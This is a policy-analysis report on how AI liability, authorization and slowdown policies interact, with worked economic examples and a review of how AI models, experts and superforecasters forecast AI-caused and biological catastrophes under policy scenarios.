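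Under liability alone, a firm that could cause $100 million of harm, but has assets of $40 million and a 50% chance of escaping suit, treats the accident as if it would cost $20 million. It therefore takes too little care. Regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator has to set one standard for all firms, which is too strict for the least dangerous and too lax for the most dangerous. When liability and regulation both apply, each firm spends on precautions the larger of what the standard requires and what the threat of suit makes worthwhile.

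Shavell concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally best, with a lower regulatory standard than regulation alone would need. A working-paper version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives an example in which firms could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without liability, the best standard requires each firm to spend about $86 on care. With liability, the best standard is $70 if firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued. The following averages per firm can be calculated from the example, in which the accident probability is e^(−0.1*x*) for a firm that spends *x* dollars on care.

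| Policy | Spending on care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $86 standard alone | $86.12 | $10.00 | $96.12 |
| $86 standard and liability | $87.02 | $8.78 | $95.80 |
| $70 standard and liability | $83.37 | $11.40 | $94.77 |

The combination that Shavell recommends has the lowest total cost but also the most expected harm. Adding liability reduces expected harm by 12% if the standard stays at $86, but if the regulator relaxes it to $70, harm is 14% higher than under the $86 standard alone. This literature calls policies "complementary" when combining them lowers the total cost to society, which can happen even if the combination leaves more risk. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether lawmakers who add liability would keep the approval standard as strict as before.

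Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, asked whether the two policies are substitutes or complements. Their argument concerns fault-based liability when a firm cannot be sure in advance how much care a court will demand, and it does not depend on firms going bankrupt or escaping suit. In the working paper behind the article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) show that this uncertainty gives a firm less reason to prevent accidents, because it might escape blame, but also a reason to take extra care, so that a court will be less likely to blame it. The firm takes too little care when the uncertainty is large, as with a new technology, and too much when it is small.

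When firms take too little care, regulation helps by setting a minimum that courts will not go below. Suppose a firm thinks the court's standard is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 units of care. If it takes 6 units, it has a 40% chance of being found at fault. If a regulation rules out any standard below 4, that chance rises to 67%, and each further unit of care reduces it faster than before. The firm then has reason to go well beyond the legal minimum. The policies are complements in this case, but when firms already take too much care, adding regulation makes the excess worse.

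Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, regard part of this argument as a conjecture and complete it. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, raises the larger objection that both models depend on courts repeating the same mistakes. Courts could correct for these mistakes, for example by doubling damages if victims sue only half the time. Schmitz proves that if courts do this and firms are equally wealthy, using both policies is never better than using the right one. If wealth varies, combining them can help, because regulation controls the firms that could not pay damages and liability controls those that could. Schmitz also points out that in the model of Kolstad and colleagues, regulation alone could produce the right amount of care.

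#### Catastrophic harm

In both original models, liability would do little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. In Shavell's example, liability adds nothing for a firm with $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued. The firm takes no more care than the $86 standard requires, even though it expects to pay up to $30,000 for harm of at most $100,000. An AI developer worth $200 billion that risked $20 trillion of harm would face at most 1% of the cost, even if victims were certain to sue. Under the example's accident formula, it would accept an accident probability 100 times as high as society would want. Doubling the damages would not help, because the developer could not pay them. Kolstad and colleagues likewise conclude that regulation should be used alone where nobody could sue successfully, and they mention new harms suspected of being catastrophic.

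Liability might still reduce catastrophic risk indirectly. A flaw that could lead to a catastrophe might cause a $1 billion accident first, and a large developer has a strong reason to prevent an accident it would have to pay for. A small competitor might be unable to pay, so Schmitz's argument about wealth applies at that scale. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that the harms that emerge once people use a system cannot be reliably foreseen, even under sophisticated pre-release rules. If the same precautions prevent both kinds of accident, and testers would have missed the flaw, liability reduces catastrophic risk further than authorization alone.

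Money cannot fully compensate victims who die, which is another reason to combine liability with safety regulation. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that the best policy may involve both in such cases. But the argument is about victims who can influence their own exposure to danger, and few people could take precautions against an AI catastrophe.

Two versions of one paper show how much the case for combining liability with testing and approval depends on the model. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that neither regulatory approval nor liability limited by the developer's wealth was enough on its own. Mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. The 2026 version reaches the best outcome through testing and approval, without liability. In the earlier model, the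 developer chooses how novel a system to build, and approval at the end leaves it free to build something too risky. The later model takes the system as given and focuses on developers who are more optimistic about its safety than society is. Such developers respond weakly to liability because they don't expect to pay. The main question for a forecaster is whether liability would change what developers build before the regulator sees it.

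#### When compliance excuses the developer

Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they follow approved safety practices. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting participating companies from tort claims (private lawsuits for harm) when users misuse their models. A weaker protection would have courts presume the company was not at fault unless the victim proves otherwise. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that could persuade companies to accept audits and disclose their practices.

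In both economic models, full immunity for compliance removes any reason to exceed the standard, so the package works no better than authorization alone. If lawmakers have also relaxed the standard because they were counting on liability, the package does worse than the stricter standard would have done alone. In Shavell's example, the expected harm with a $70 standard and no threat of suit is about $50 per firm, five times the harm under the $86 standard alone. Shavell notes, as do Kolstad and colleagues, that courts do not normally accept compliance as a complete defense.

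The argument for immunity from liability is strongest when a program is voluntary and companies would otherwise refuse to join. The resulting inspections could then justify losing some liability. Companies need no such incentive when authorization is mandatory, so a package that combines mandatory authorization with immunity reduces liability for little benefit.

### Liability and slowdown

Liability could slow AI development even without a speed limit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, where the leader decides when to deploy it. A catastrophe would hurt both companies equally, whichever caused it, so the loss cancels out of the decision and gives neither a reason to wait. Liability gives the leader a reason to wait because only the company that deploys pays the penalty. Before deploying, a company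 must expect a value 1 + (1 − *π*)*D*/*I* times as high as it would without liability, where *I* is the investment, *π* the probability that deployment is safe and *D* the private penalty. With a 10% chance of failure and a penalty of five times the investment, the required value rises by half.

Under this version of liability, the company would have to set money aside before deployment, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, so that it could not spend the money or lose it in bankruptcy. The company would forfeit the money for conduct that a court could establish before any disaster, such as deploying an unsafe system without independent certification. This largely avoids Shavell's problem of limited assets. Because it requires someone to certify systems, it also complements authorization.

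If liability slows companies down, its effect overlaps with that of a legally required slowdown. Suppose the threat of lawsuits would lead a developer to wait 20 days before using a new model for research, and a law requires 60. With both in place, the developer waits 60 days, not 80. The overlap is probably small under ordinary liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that clearer liability and stricter documentation rules would affect the pace of development less than people usually suggest. Where potential harms far exceed what a developer's assets could cover, liability might not affect the pace at all.

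Insurance could strengthen the incentive that liability gives companies to be careful, because insurers can charge careful companies less and want to prevent losses they would have to cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most AI harms seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risks as different. Its author favors making developers alone strictly liable for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents, up to a limit. The limit makes the risk easier to insure but leaves the public to bear any losses above it.

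A slowdown and liability can also support each other. When companies are racing, one that stops to fix a flaw may lose its lead. A slowdown that applies to all the leading companies makes this less likely, and liability gives them a reason to spend the extra time on safety. The effect depends on the slowdown covering every serious competitor.

### How a package could backfire

The most common objection to a slowdown is that development would move to countries with weaker rules. In September, Brookings asked its experts *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). Mengesha describes the wider dilemma of holding developers accountable without driving innovation offshore.

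A package can reduce risk even if some development moves abroad. Suppose it halves the risk from the work that stays. If the work that moves is as dangerous as it was before any regulation, the total risk falls unless all the work moves. If moving makes the work twice as dangerous, perhaps because security abroad is poor, the total risk rises once more than a third of the work moves. In general, if a package removes a share *r* of the risk from work that stays, and work abroad is *k* times as dangerous as unregulated work at home, the package breaks even when a share *r*/(*k* − 1 + *r*) of the work moves. This formula leaves out work that was already abroad, which might speed up or slow down in response.

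Moving abroad is costly, so companies might tolerate any single measure but leave under all three. Forecasts for the single measures could not capture this negative interaction. But some measures are harder to escape than others. A developer can avoid a national limit on training by training elsewhere, but it still needs authorization to sell its model in the country it left, and victims there may still be able to sue. Adding authorization to a limit on training might therefore reduce the gain from moving, and an international agreement would reduce it further. Neither helps much against a foreign developer that has no interest in the American market.

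Competition abroad can also weaken safety at home. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has proposed lowering required safeguards if another company passes a dangerous capability threshold without them. Under such a rule, one unregulated developer's progress could lead to looser restrictions on everyone else.

Authorization might cause a different kind of displacement, in which developers keep powerful models for their own use instead of submitting them for release. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a framework that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, warns that models can become dangerous inside a company before their public release. Suppose authorization prevents 1.2 points of risk from public use but adds 0.4 points by encouraging secret internal use, for a net reduction of 0.8 points. If a slowdown also restricts internal use and prevents those 0.4 points,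 authorization contributes the full 1.2. The side effect of authorization is then a reason to add the slowdown. ARI instead applies its safety standards and inspections to both internal and external use.

A pause might also let computing power build up. If the largest available training run triples in size every year, and runs are six months apart, each is about 1.7 times as large as the one before. If a pause cancels one run, the next is three times as large as the last one tested. Dung and Mai list sudden jumps in capability among the conditions that could defeat several safety techniques at once. Such a jump might also defeat an approval test designed for small steps.

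Researchers would still have had six more months to prepare. Regulators could lift the pause gradually, limiting how much larger each run may be than the last. Regulators could also limit the accumulation of chips, as the SAFE AI Act draft would allow through its power over development inputs. If companies expected a long pause, they might buy fewer chips. The danger is greatest when a pause is short and has a known end date and no plan for what follows.

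Finally, rules may protect the companies that are already ahead. A fixed compliance cost of $20 million is 0.2% of a $10 billion training budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Requirements to set aside capital favor rich companies even more, and a slowdown can prevent challengers from catching up. ARI would cover only developers that have begun a training run of at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The exemption protects small companies, but some may later build dangerous models with less computing power, so ARI wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly.

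Entrenchment could also reduce risk, since a few large developers are easier to inspect and may race less. But if they all use similar methods and one has a flaw, the others may share it. A regulator that depends on them for expertise may also become reluctant to act against them.

### What ARI's framework implies

In its framework, ARI argues that three policies complement each other: safety standards set by the government, inspections to check that companies meet them, and confidential reports to the government on how far companies have automated AI research. These are different policies from a slowdown, authorization and liability. ARI calls its three "inseparable". It argues that without government standards, companies would define safety for themselves; without inspections, the public would have to rely on companies' promises; and without the reports, only the companies could tell whether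 the standards still applied to the most advanced models.

Standards and inspections probably depend on each other only in part. Companies might follow an unchecked standard to avoid bad publicity, and inspectors might find an obvious danger without a standard to compare it with. ARI says that standards are meaningless if nobody checks them. If that is literally true, and inspections are also worthless without standards, the interaction is strongly positive, because neither measure removes any risk alone and the whole effect comes from the combination.

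The weaker reading does not require a positive interaction. Suppose standards alone would remove 10% of the risk, inspections alone 12%, and both together 20%. Dropping standards would lower the reduction by 8 percentage points and dropping inspections would lower it by 10, so both are worth keeping. Yet if the two measures worked independently, together they would remove 20.8% of the risk, slightly more than the package does. To show a positive interaction, ARI would need to argue that each measure removes less risk alone than it does when added to the other.

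ARI comes closer when it argues that cycles of setting standards and checking compliance work only if AI capabilities advance at a pace the cycles can match. If that is true, slowing development would make regulation more effective, as in the example of the agency that could test only 12 models a year. ARI would require companies to report on research automation every quarter, and within four business days of an important change, but it does not propose a speed limit. A regulator could learn from the reports that it was falling behind, but they would slow development only if the regulator acted on them.

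The framework also has a backup in case its other parts fail. Senior officials could order a company to stop developing or using a dangerous model, and the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court to extend it. When the standards work, the backup's effect overlaps with theirs. It would add most where inspectors found a danger that the standards had missed. If the inspectors missed it too, officials might have no reason to issue the order.

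Under ARI's proposal, passing an inspection would give a developer no immunity and no presumption in its favor, so inspections would neither weaken nor strengthen the effect of developer liability. Private inspectors could also face liability. ARI would give them limited protection while government inspectors were checking the same things, and would remove it once the public depended mainly on the private inspectors' work. Holding inspectors liable would be a way to make the tests more reliable, and in the earlier table the quality of the test determined how low the risk could go.

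## Forecasts by AI models under policy scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute has begun asking AI models, as well as people, to forecast catastrophes. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that shows four AI models' estimates of the probabilities of various catastrophes.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute picks the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and keeps only one model per family. Its launch announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), lists the first four as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), describes a weekly run in which each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it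 finds, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale.

The main outcome is a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. AIRO reports the unweighted median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. The models gave these figures on September 10:

| Period | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
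| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The four models' forecasts of the probability of AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6% and a mean of 5.25%. Because the middle two forecasts average 6% and neither exceeds 7.5%, both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's forecast was therefore well below the other three and only a quarter of the median, which the median and mean alone do not show. It was close to the 2% that the institute's human experts gave on a similar question.

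These are all baseline forecasts. The launch announcement also mentions preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios, which the institute presents in an accompanying white paper. The announcement does not name the policies or give any results, so it has no figures for single policies or packages to compare with the independence benchmark.

AIRO's method would suit a comparison of policy packages with single policies. Three policies give eight scenarios, from no policy to all three, and running each scenario five times on four models would take 160 research sessions. A model could make its forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 in the same session. The wording of the scenarios would matter as much as their number. "A slowdown" could mean a 60-day wait or a ten-year cap on computing power. If a model interpreted it one way on its own and another way in the package, the forecasts would show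 a false interaction between the policies.

An independence benchmark is the risk expected under a package if its policies worked independently, and calculating it from AI models' forecasts requires those forecasts to be probabilities. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) instead used OpenAI models to rate scenarios of harm from AI-generated media in the US news system of 2029. The model was prompted to set up a panel of five judges, who would score each scenario for severity, magnitude and plausibility. These ratings can help policymakers decide which scenarios deserve attention, but multiplying them would not give an independence benchmark, because a scenario whose severity falls from 4 to 2 has not necessarily become half as harmful. The same model also produced all five judges' scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement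 among five people.

### Why the capability condition is not a slowdown

The announcement reports one conditional forecast, about the speed of AI progress. Each model predicted the highest ECI score that any AI model would have reached by March 10, 2027, and the median prediction was 176. Each model then assumed faster progress, with the score reaching the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level it had given a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, the forecast risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. This would raise the ensemble's forecast from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

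It is tempting to run this result backwards and treat it as an estimate of what a slowdown would achieve. Suppose the factor of 1.42 held on average for the faster half of possible outcomes. The two halves have to average out to the unconditional forecast, so the slower half would have a factor of 0.58:

0.5 × 1.42 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 1

Slower progress would then appear to remove 42% of the risk, but a six-month speed limit would remove less than that. A high score next March could be dangerous in itself, but it might also mean that researchers had found a much better training method, which would raise expectations for 2028 and 2029 too. A law that kept the March score down would not make the method disappear, so the risk from that later progress would remain.

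A slowdown could also give testers more time per model, push development abroad, or lead companies to stockpile chips, none of which a disappointing score would do. A low score also does not necessarily mean that capabilities have stalled. The index can cover only models that somebody has benchmarked, so if an approval rule kept strong models inside the companies that built them, the best public models could stop improving while unreleased ones continued to improve.

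### Comparing scenarios within each model

If AIRO or a similar project publishes forecasts for a package and its parts, readers will probably see the medians first, but calculating the interaction between the policies from those medians can give the wrong answer. In the following invented example, four models' forecasts have the same median and range as AIRO's for 2050, and each model treats a slowdown and authorization as exactly independent.

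| Model | Baseline | Slowdown | Authorization | Both | Independence benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| B | 6.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| C | 6.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| D | 7.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Median | 6.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

No model forecasts any interaction between the policies. But someone who had only the medians would calculate a benchmark of 6% × 0.75 × 0.75 = 3.375%, see that the package's median risk is almost 0.4 percentage points lower, and wrongly infer synergy. The gap arises because models B and C differ on which policy reduces risk. Each policy alone leaves one of their two forecasts unchanged, while the package lowers both.

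A ratio of medians can differ from the median of the ratios. The safe procedure is to calculate the relative reduction and the interaction for each model separately, and take medians only at the end. AIRO's headline figures have the same problem. Dividing 6% by 8.5% suggests that AI accounts for 71% of all catastrophic risk by 2050, but the two medians may come from different pairs of models. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated a ratio for each respondent when it put a comparable question to its expert panel.

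Forecasts compared across scenarios should also come from the same models. The models included in AIRO change as new ones rise in the index, so the median can move even when no model has revised its forecast. For example, if the middle two forecasts were both 6% and a model at 8% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise to 6.75%. A package forecast from one month should therefore not be compared with single-policy forecasts from another.

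### Variation between runs

The same model can give different answers when asked the same question again. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, repeating the question five times for each model at each of its reasoning settings. Differences between models and settings accounted for 54% of the variation in single answers (a reliability of 0.54), and differences between runs accounted for the rest. Averaging five runs raised the reliability to 0.85.

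At their default settings, the models' five-run averages had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. Together with the reliability figures, this implies that a single model's answers varied by very roughly 4 points from run to run. Kauk's sample included many cheap and weak models, and the best models may vary less. But Kauk allowed no web access, and models that do their own research can find different sources each time.

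An interaction is more sensitive to this variation than a single forecast because it combines several of them. For two policies with separate risks *R*₁ and *R*₂, a baseline of *R*₀ and a package risk of *P*, the interaction measured against simple addition is

*R*₁ + *R*₂ − *R*₀ − *P*.

If each forecast varies independently with a standard deviation of *σ*, and a researcher averages *n* runs per scenario, the estimated interaction has a standard error of 2*σ*/√*n*. With a *σ* of 1 point and five runs, the standard error is 0.9 points, more than twice the false synergy in the table above. Measuring an interaction of 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.2 would take 100 runs per scenario, or 1,600 if *σ* were 4 points.

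Asking about every scenario in one session would need fewer runs. If a model finds an alarming article and raises all its forecasts by a fifth, the ratios between them stay the same. But a model that sees all the scenarios together may simply multiply the single-policy effects to get the package forecast, which would make the interaction zero by construction. A careful study would try both formats, using separate sessions to test whether the model forecasts an interaction when it cannot easily reuse its earlier answers.

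More runs would not remove errors that the models share. Kauk found a median estimate of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk argues that the models' agreement probably reflects their training data, including published polls, and the way developers aligned them. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Forecasts for policy packages could also agree because of shared sources. Models that search the web for AI policy may all find ARI's statement that its three measures are inseparable. If all four models then forecast a strong interaction, their forecasts would not be four independent judgments.

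The models also agreed on the likely cause, choosing loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, and malicious use almost never. A model that answers this way should forecast little risk reduction from a policy that mainly stops criminals from obtaining dangerous systems, and more from one that restricts what developers do internally. Any forecast for a package thus depends partly on which catastrophes make up the baseline, so it would help to ask each model for that breakdown before asking about the policies.

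### Accuracy on ordinary questions

The case for taking such forecasts seriously is based largely on ForecastBench, which the institute runs. People and AI models answer questions about events that have not happened yet, and the institute scores their answers later. According to Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, some questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, and a program generates the others from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices.

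A Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, which count as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

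Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The models have improved since then but are still compared with those same scores. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI now matches the best human teams, but it gives no reason to doubt the models' accuracy on questions of this type.

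The type of question is a bigger problem for policy forecasts. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) found that, as of August 11, 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had done worse than that price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters. Much of a good score on these questions therefore comes from staying close to the market price. No market offers a reliable price for the risk of an AI catastrophe in 2050 under three hypothetical laws.

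In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters say that AI does well on subjects with plenty of numerical data, such as weather, sport and finance, but struggles with geopolitical questions where data are sparse and context matters. AI governance has even less data than most geopolitical questions.

Even the pace of AI progress, which determines how much development a slowdown would delay, has been hard to forecast. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Forecasters who underestimate progress will tend to underestimate both the baseline risk and how much development a speed limit would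 delay.

### Accuracy on conditional questions

AI models that forecast well on ordinary questions may do worse on conditional ones. Alexander, who talked to researchers at the institute, reports that they tested this in about late 2025 and found the models of the time significantly worse when a question began with "if". The models seemed partly to misunderstand what such questions meant. In November 2026 the researchers thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they expect gradual improvement. They are preparing a new benchmark to measure the gap.

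*ForecastBench-Sim*, published that month, avoids the main difficulty, which is that a real-world forecast can be scored against only one outcome. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran computer simulations up to a certain point, gave 24 AI models a written report on the situation, and asked them what would happen next. They then replayed each simulation 1,000 times from the same point with different random events. If something happened in 300 replays, its true probability was about 30%, and they could score forecasts against that figure.

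One set of questions came from Freeciv, a strategy game in which five civilizations compete. A model gave the probability of a later event, learned one true fact about what happened later in the game, and answered again. When the fact changed the event's probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move, and on average the revised forecasts were no more accurate than the original ones. No model did better than a forecast that ignored the fact and used the event's frequency in other games.

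Most of that failure came from the starting forecasts rather than the revisions. After learning the fact, the models had an average squared error of 0.119, equivalent to missing the true probability by about 34 percentage points. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the fact came out, and didn't revise it afterward, would have scored 0.015. A policy forecast can likewise give a plausible relative reduction in risk but, because its baseline is poor, be badly wrong about the reduction in percentage points.

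Lee and colleagues also tested interventions, which are closer to policies. In a disease simulator, they told the models that a quarter, a half or nine tenths of a population of 5,000 would receive a vaccine on day 21. The models forecast new infections over the following weeks. All 23 models that answered every question were much more accurate than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Their average error was about 0.7 on the researchers' scale, compared with 2.86 for that forecast. More capable models did better. The models were least accurate when a quarter of the population received the vaccine.

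This is the most encouraging evidence that AI models can forecast a policy's effects, but the task was much easier than forecasting the effects of an AI law. The prompt stated that the vaccine cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95%, and the mechanics of epidemics are well documented. Even so, when no vaccine was involved, only seven of the 24 models did better than standard epidemic equations applied to the same report. Nobody has comparable equations for AI catastrophes, and nobody knows what share of dangerous models an approval rule would stop.

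Lee and colleagues asked AI models to forecast rare events in a city simulator, where the average true probability was 1.5%. Every model overestimated the risk, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%, although the more capable models did so by less. If a model exaggerates all risks by the same factor, its estimates of relative risk reduction are unaffected. If it adds a roughly constant amount to each risk, policies can seem to overlap when they don't. For example, if the true risk is 4% and either of two policies halves it, both together would cut it to 1%, as expected if their effects are independent. A model that adds 2 percentage points to every answer would forecast 6% with no policy, 4% with either policy and 3% with both. Independent effects would bring the model's 6% down to 2.67%, so its 3% forecast would make the package seem less effective than it is.

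AIRO's models may do better than these results suggest. They research each question, whereas Lee and colleagues gave models only a written report and requested the lowest reasoning setting where possible. AIRO's 0.01% forecast for the next 12 months also shows that recent models can give very low probabilities, though it doesn't show that those probabilities are accurate.

Lee and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to set the upper end of their forecasts too low. Outcomes should exceed a forecast's 75th percentile a quarter of the time, but they exceeded it 55.8% of the time in Freeciv forecasts made 150 turns ahead. In 20-week forecasts based on real records of measles in American states from 1928 to 1962, they exceeded it 82.3% of the time. If AIRO's models make the same error about AI capabilities, the fast progress in its capability condition, which raises their risk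 forecast by 42%, is more likely than the one-in-four chance they assign to it.

Each question involved only a vaccine, so none of the simulated interventions was a package. The method could easily be extended to packages, and in a disease simulation the interaction between measures can be large. In a simple textbook model where each infected person initially infects 2.4 others, about 88% of the population eventually catches the disease. A measure that cuts transmission by 40% lowers this to about 54%. Two such measures together stop the epidemic almost completely, because each infected person then infects fewer than one other. The independence benchmark would give about 33% infected, and simple addition would give 20%. A researcher who put both measures into the simulator could find out whether AI models forecast the near-complete stop or just multiply the separate effects.

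## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

Among studies of human forecasters, one on human-caused epidemics comes closest to comparing a package of policies with its parts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the probability that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also asked how large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots, might change that probability.

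### The biorisk study

The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% without any conditions, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This was one of 13 capability scenarios, and several others raised the forecast by a similar amount.

For the policy questions, the forecasters had to assume that AI had already enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes two measures that they then considered:

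- **Model safeguards.** Frontier models would have to be proprietary, with closed weights, so that nobody outside the company could download the numbers that make the model work. Companies would also have to guard against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules.
- **Synthesis screening.** Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids (made-to-order DNA and RNA) to screen customers and orders for suspicious requests.

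| Scenario | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both measures in force | 0.4% |

The package lowers the forecast risk by 0.85 percentage points, a relative reduction of 68%. This reverses almost nine tenths of the 0.95-point increase from the AI capability.

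The institute plots the forecasts for each measure alone on a chart and gives a number only for the combination. The two numbers it gives, 1.25% and 0.4%, are still enough to calculate what the single measures would have to achieve for the interaction to be positive. The independence benchmark is the product of the risks under the two single measures, divided by 1.25%. For two equally strong measures, it would equal the package's 0.4% if each alone left a risk of about 0.71%. If each left 0.9%, the benchmark would be 0.65% and the package would do much better than the benchmark. If each left 0.6%, the benchmark would be 0.29% and the package would do worse.

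Rounding widens the range of uncertain cases. A reported 0.4% could be from 0.35% to 0.45%, so the break-even figure for each measure could be from 0.66% to 0.75%. As with the AI models, an analyst should calculate the interaction for each forecaster before taking a median.

There may be some risk that neither measure can reduce. Such risk makes independent measures seem to overlap, as a constant overestimate in an AI model's forecasts does. Suppose that 0.3 percentage points of the 1.25% risk come from laboratory accidents and other causes that neither measure affects, and that each measure independently removes 60% of the rest. Either measure alone then leaves a risk of 0.68%, and both together leave 0.45%, compared with a benchmark of 0.37%.

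The model safeguards are also a small package, made up of closed weights and protection against jailbreaking. Closed weights do little if the company's own chatbot will explain how to make a virus, and users who can download the model can strip out its protection against jailbreaking. The two measures probably depend heavily on each other, but a forecast that treats them as one can't show that interaction.

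### Why the two safeguards might interact

The steps an attacker must complete suggest how model safeguards and screening would combine. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modeled epidemics started by individuals or very small groups, using six parameters: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would still be caught or stopped, the share who would try, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Righetti estimated that AI coaching in laboratory work and attack planning would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

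In a model of this kind, AI safeguards reduce the share of people who could make a virus, while screening increases the share who are stopped. Because the two measures act on different steps, their combined effect would match the independence benchmark if neither changed the other's effect.

But Righetti also lists evading DNA screening as something AI might teach an attacker. If it does, model safeguards would make screening more effective. Suppose safeguards halve the number of people who can make a virus, and screening stops 60% of attackers, or only 30% if AI helps them evade it. From a starting risk of 1.25%, safeguards alone leave 0.63% and screening alone leaves 0.88%. Both together leave 0.25%, which is below the independence benchmark of 0.44%, so the interaction is positive.

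The number of companies the screening law covers matters just as much. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide for policymakers and funders, models an attacker who tries one supplier after another. In this model, screening by a few companies achieves almost nothing because the attacker can go elsewhere, but its effect grows quickly once more than 50% to 60% of suppliers take part. The guide sets a target of 80%.

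About 25% of the suppliers of gene-length DNA are in the United States, 11% in the European Union and 33% in China. Laws in the United States and the European Union would therefore cover 36% of suppliers, and adding China would bring the total to 69%. Forecasters who disagree about whether "major economies" includes China are imagining policies on opposite sides of the threshold. Voluntary screening elsewhere would raise both totals, but IFP considers two decades of voluntary effort insufficient. As of June 2026, governments had not yet put mandates into effect.

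### How well the forecasters anticipated AI's effects

Most of the forecasters thought that AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by the time the study came out. The condition for the 1.5% forecast had therefore been met.

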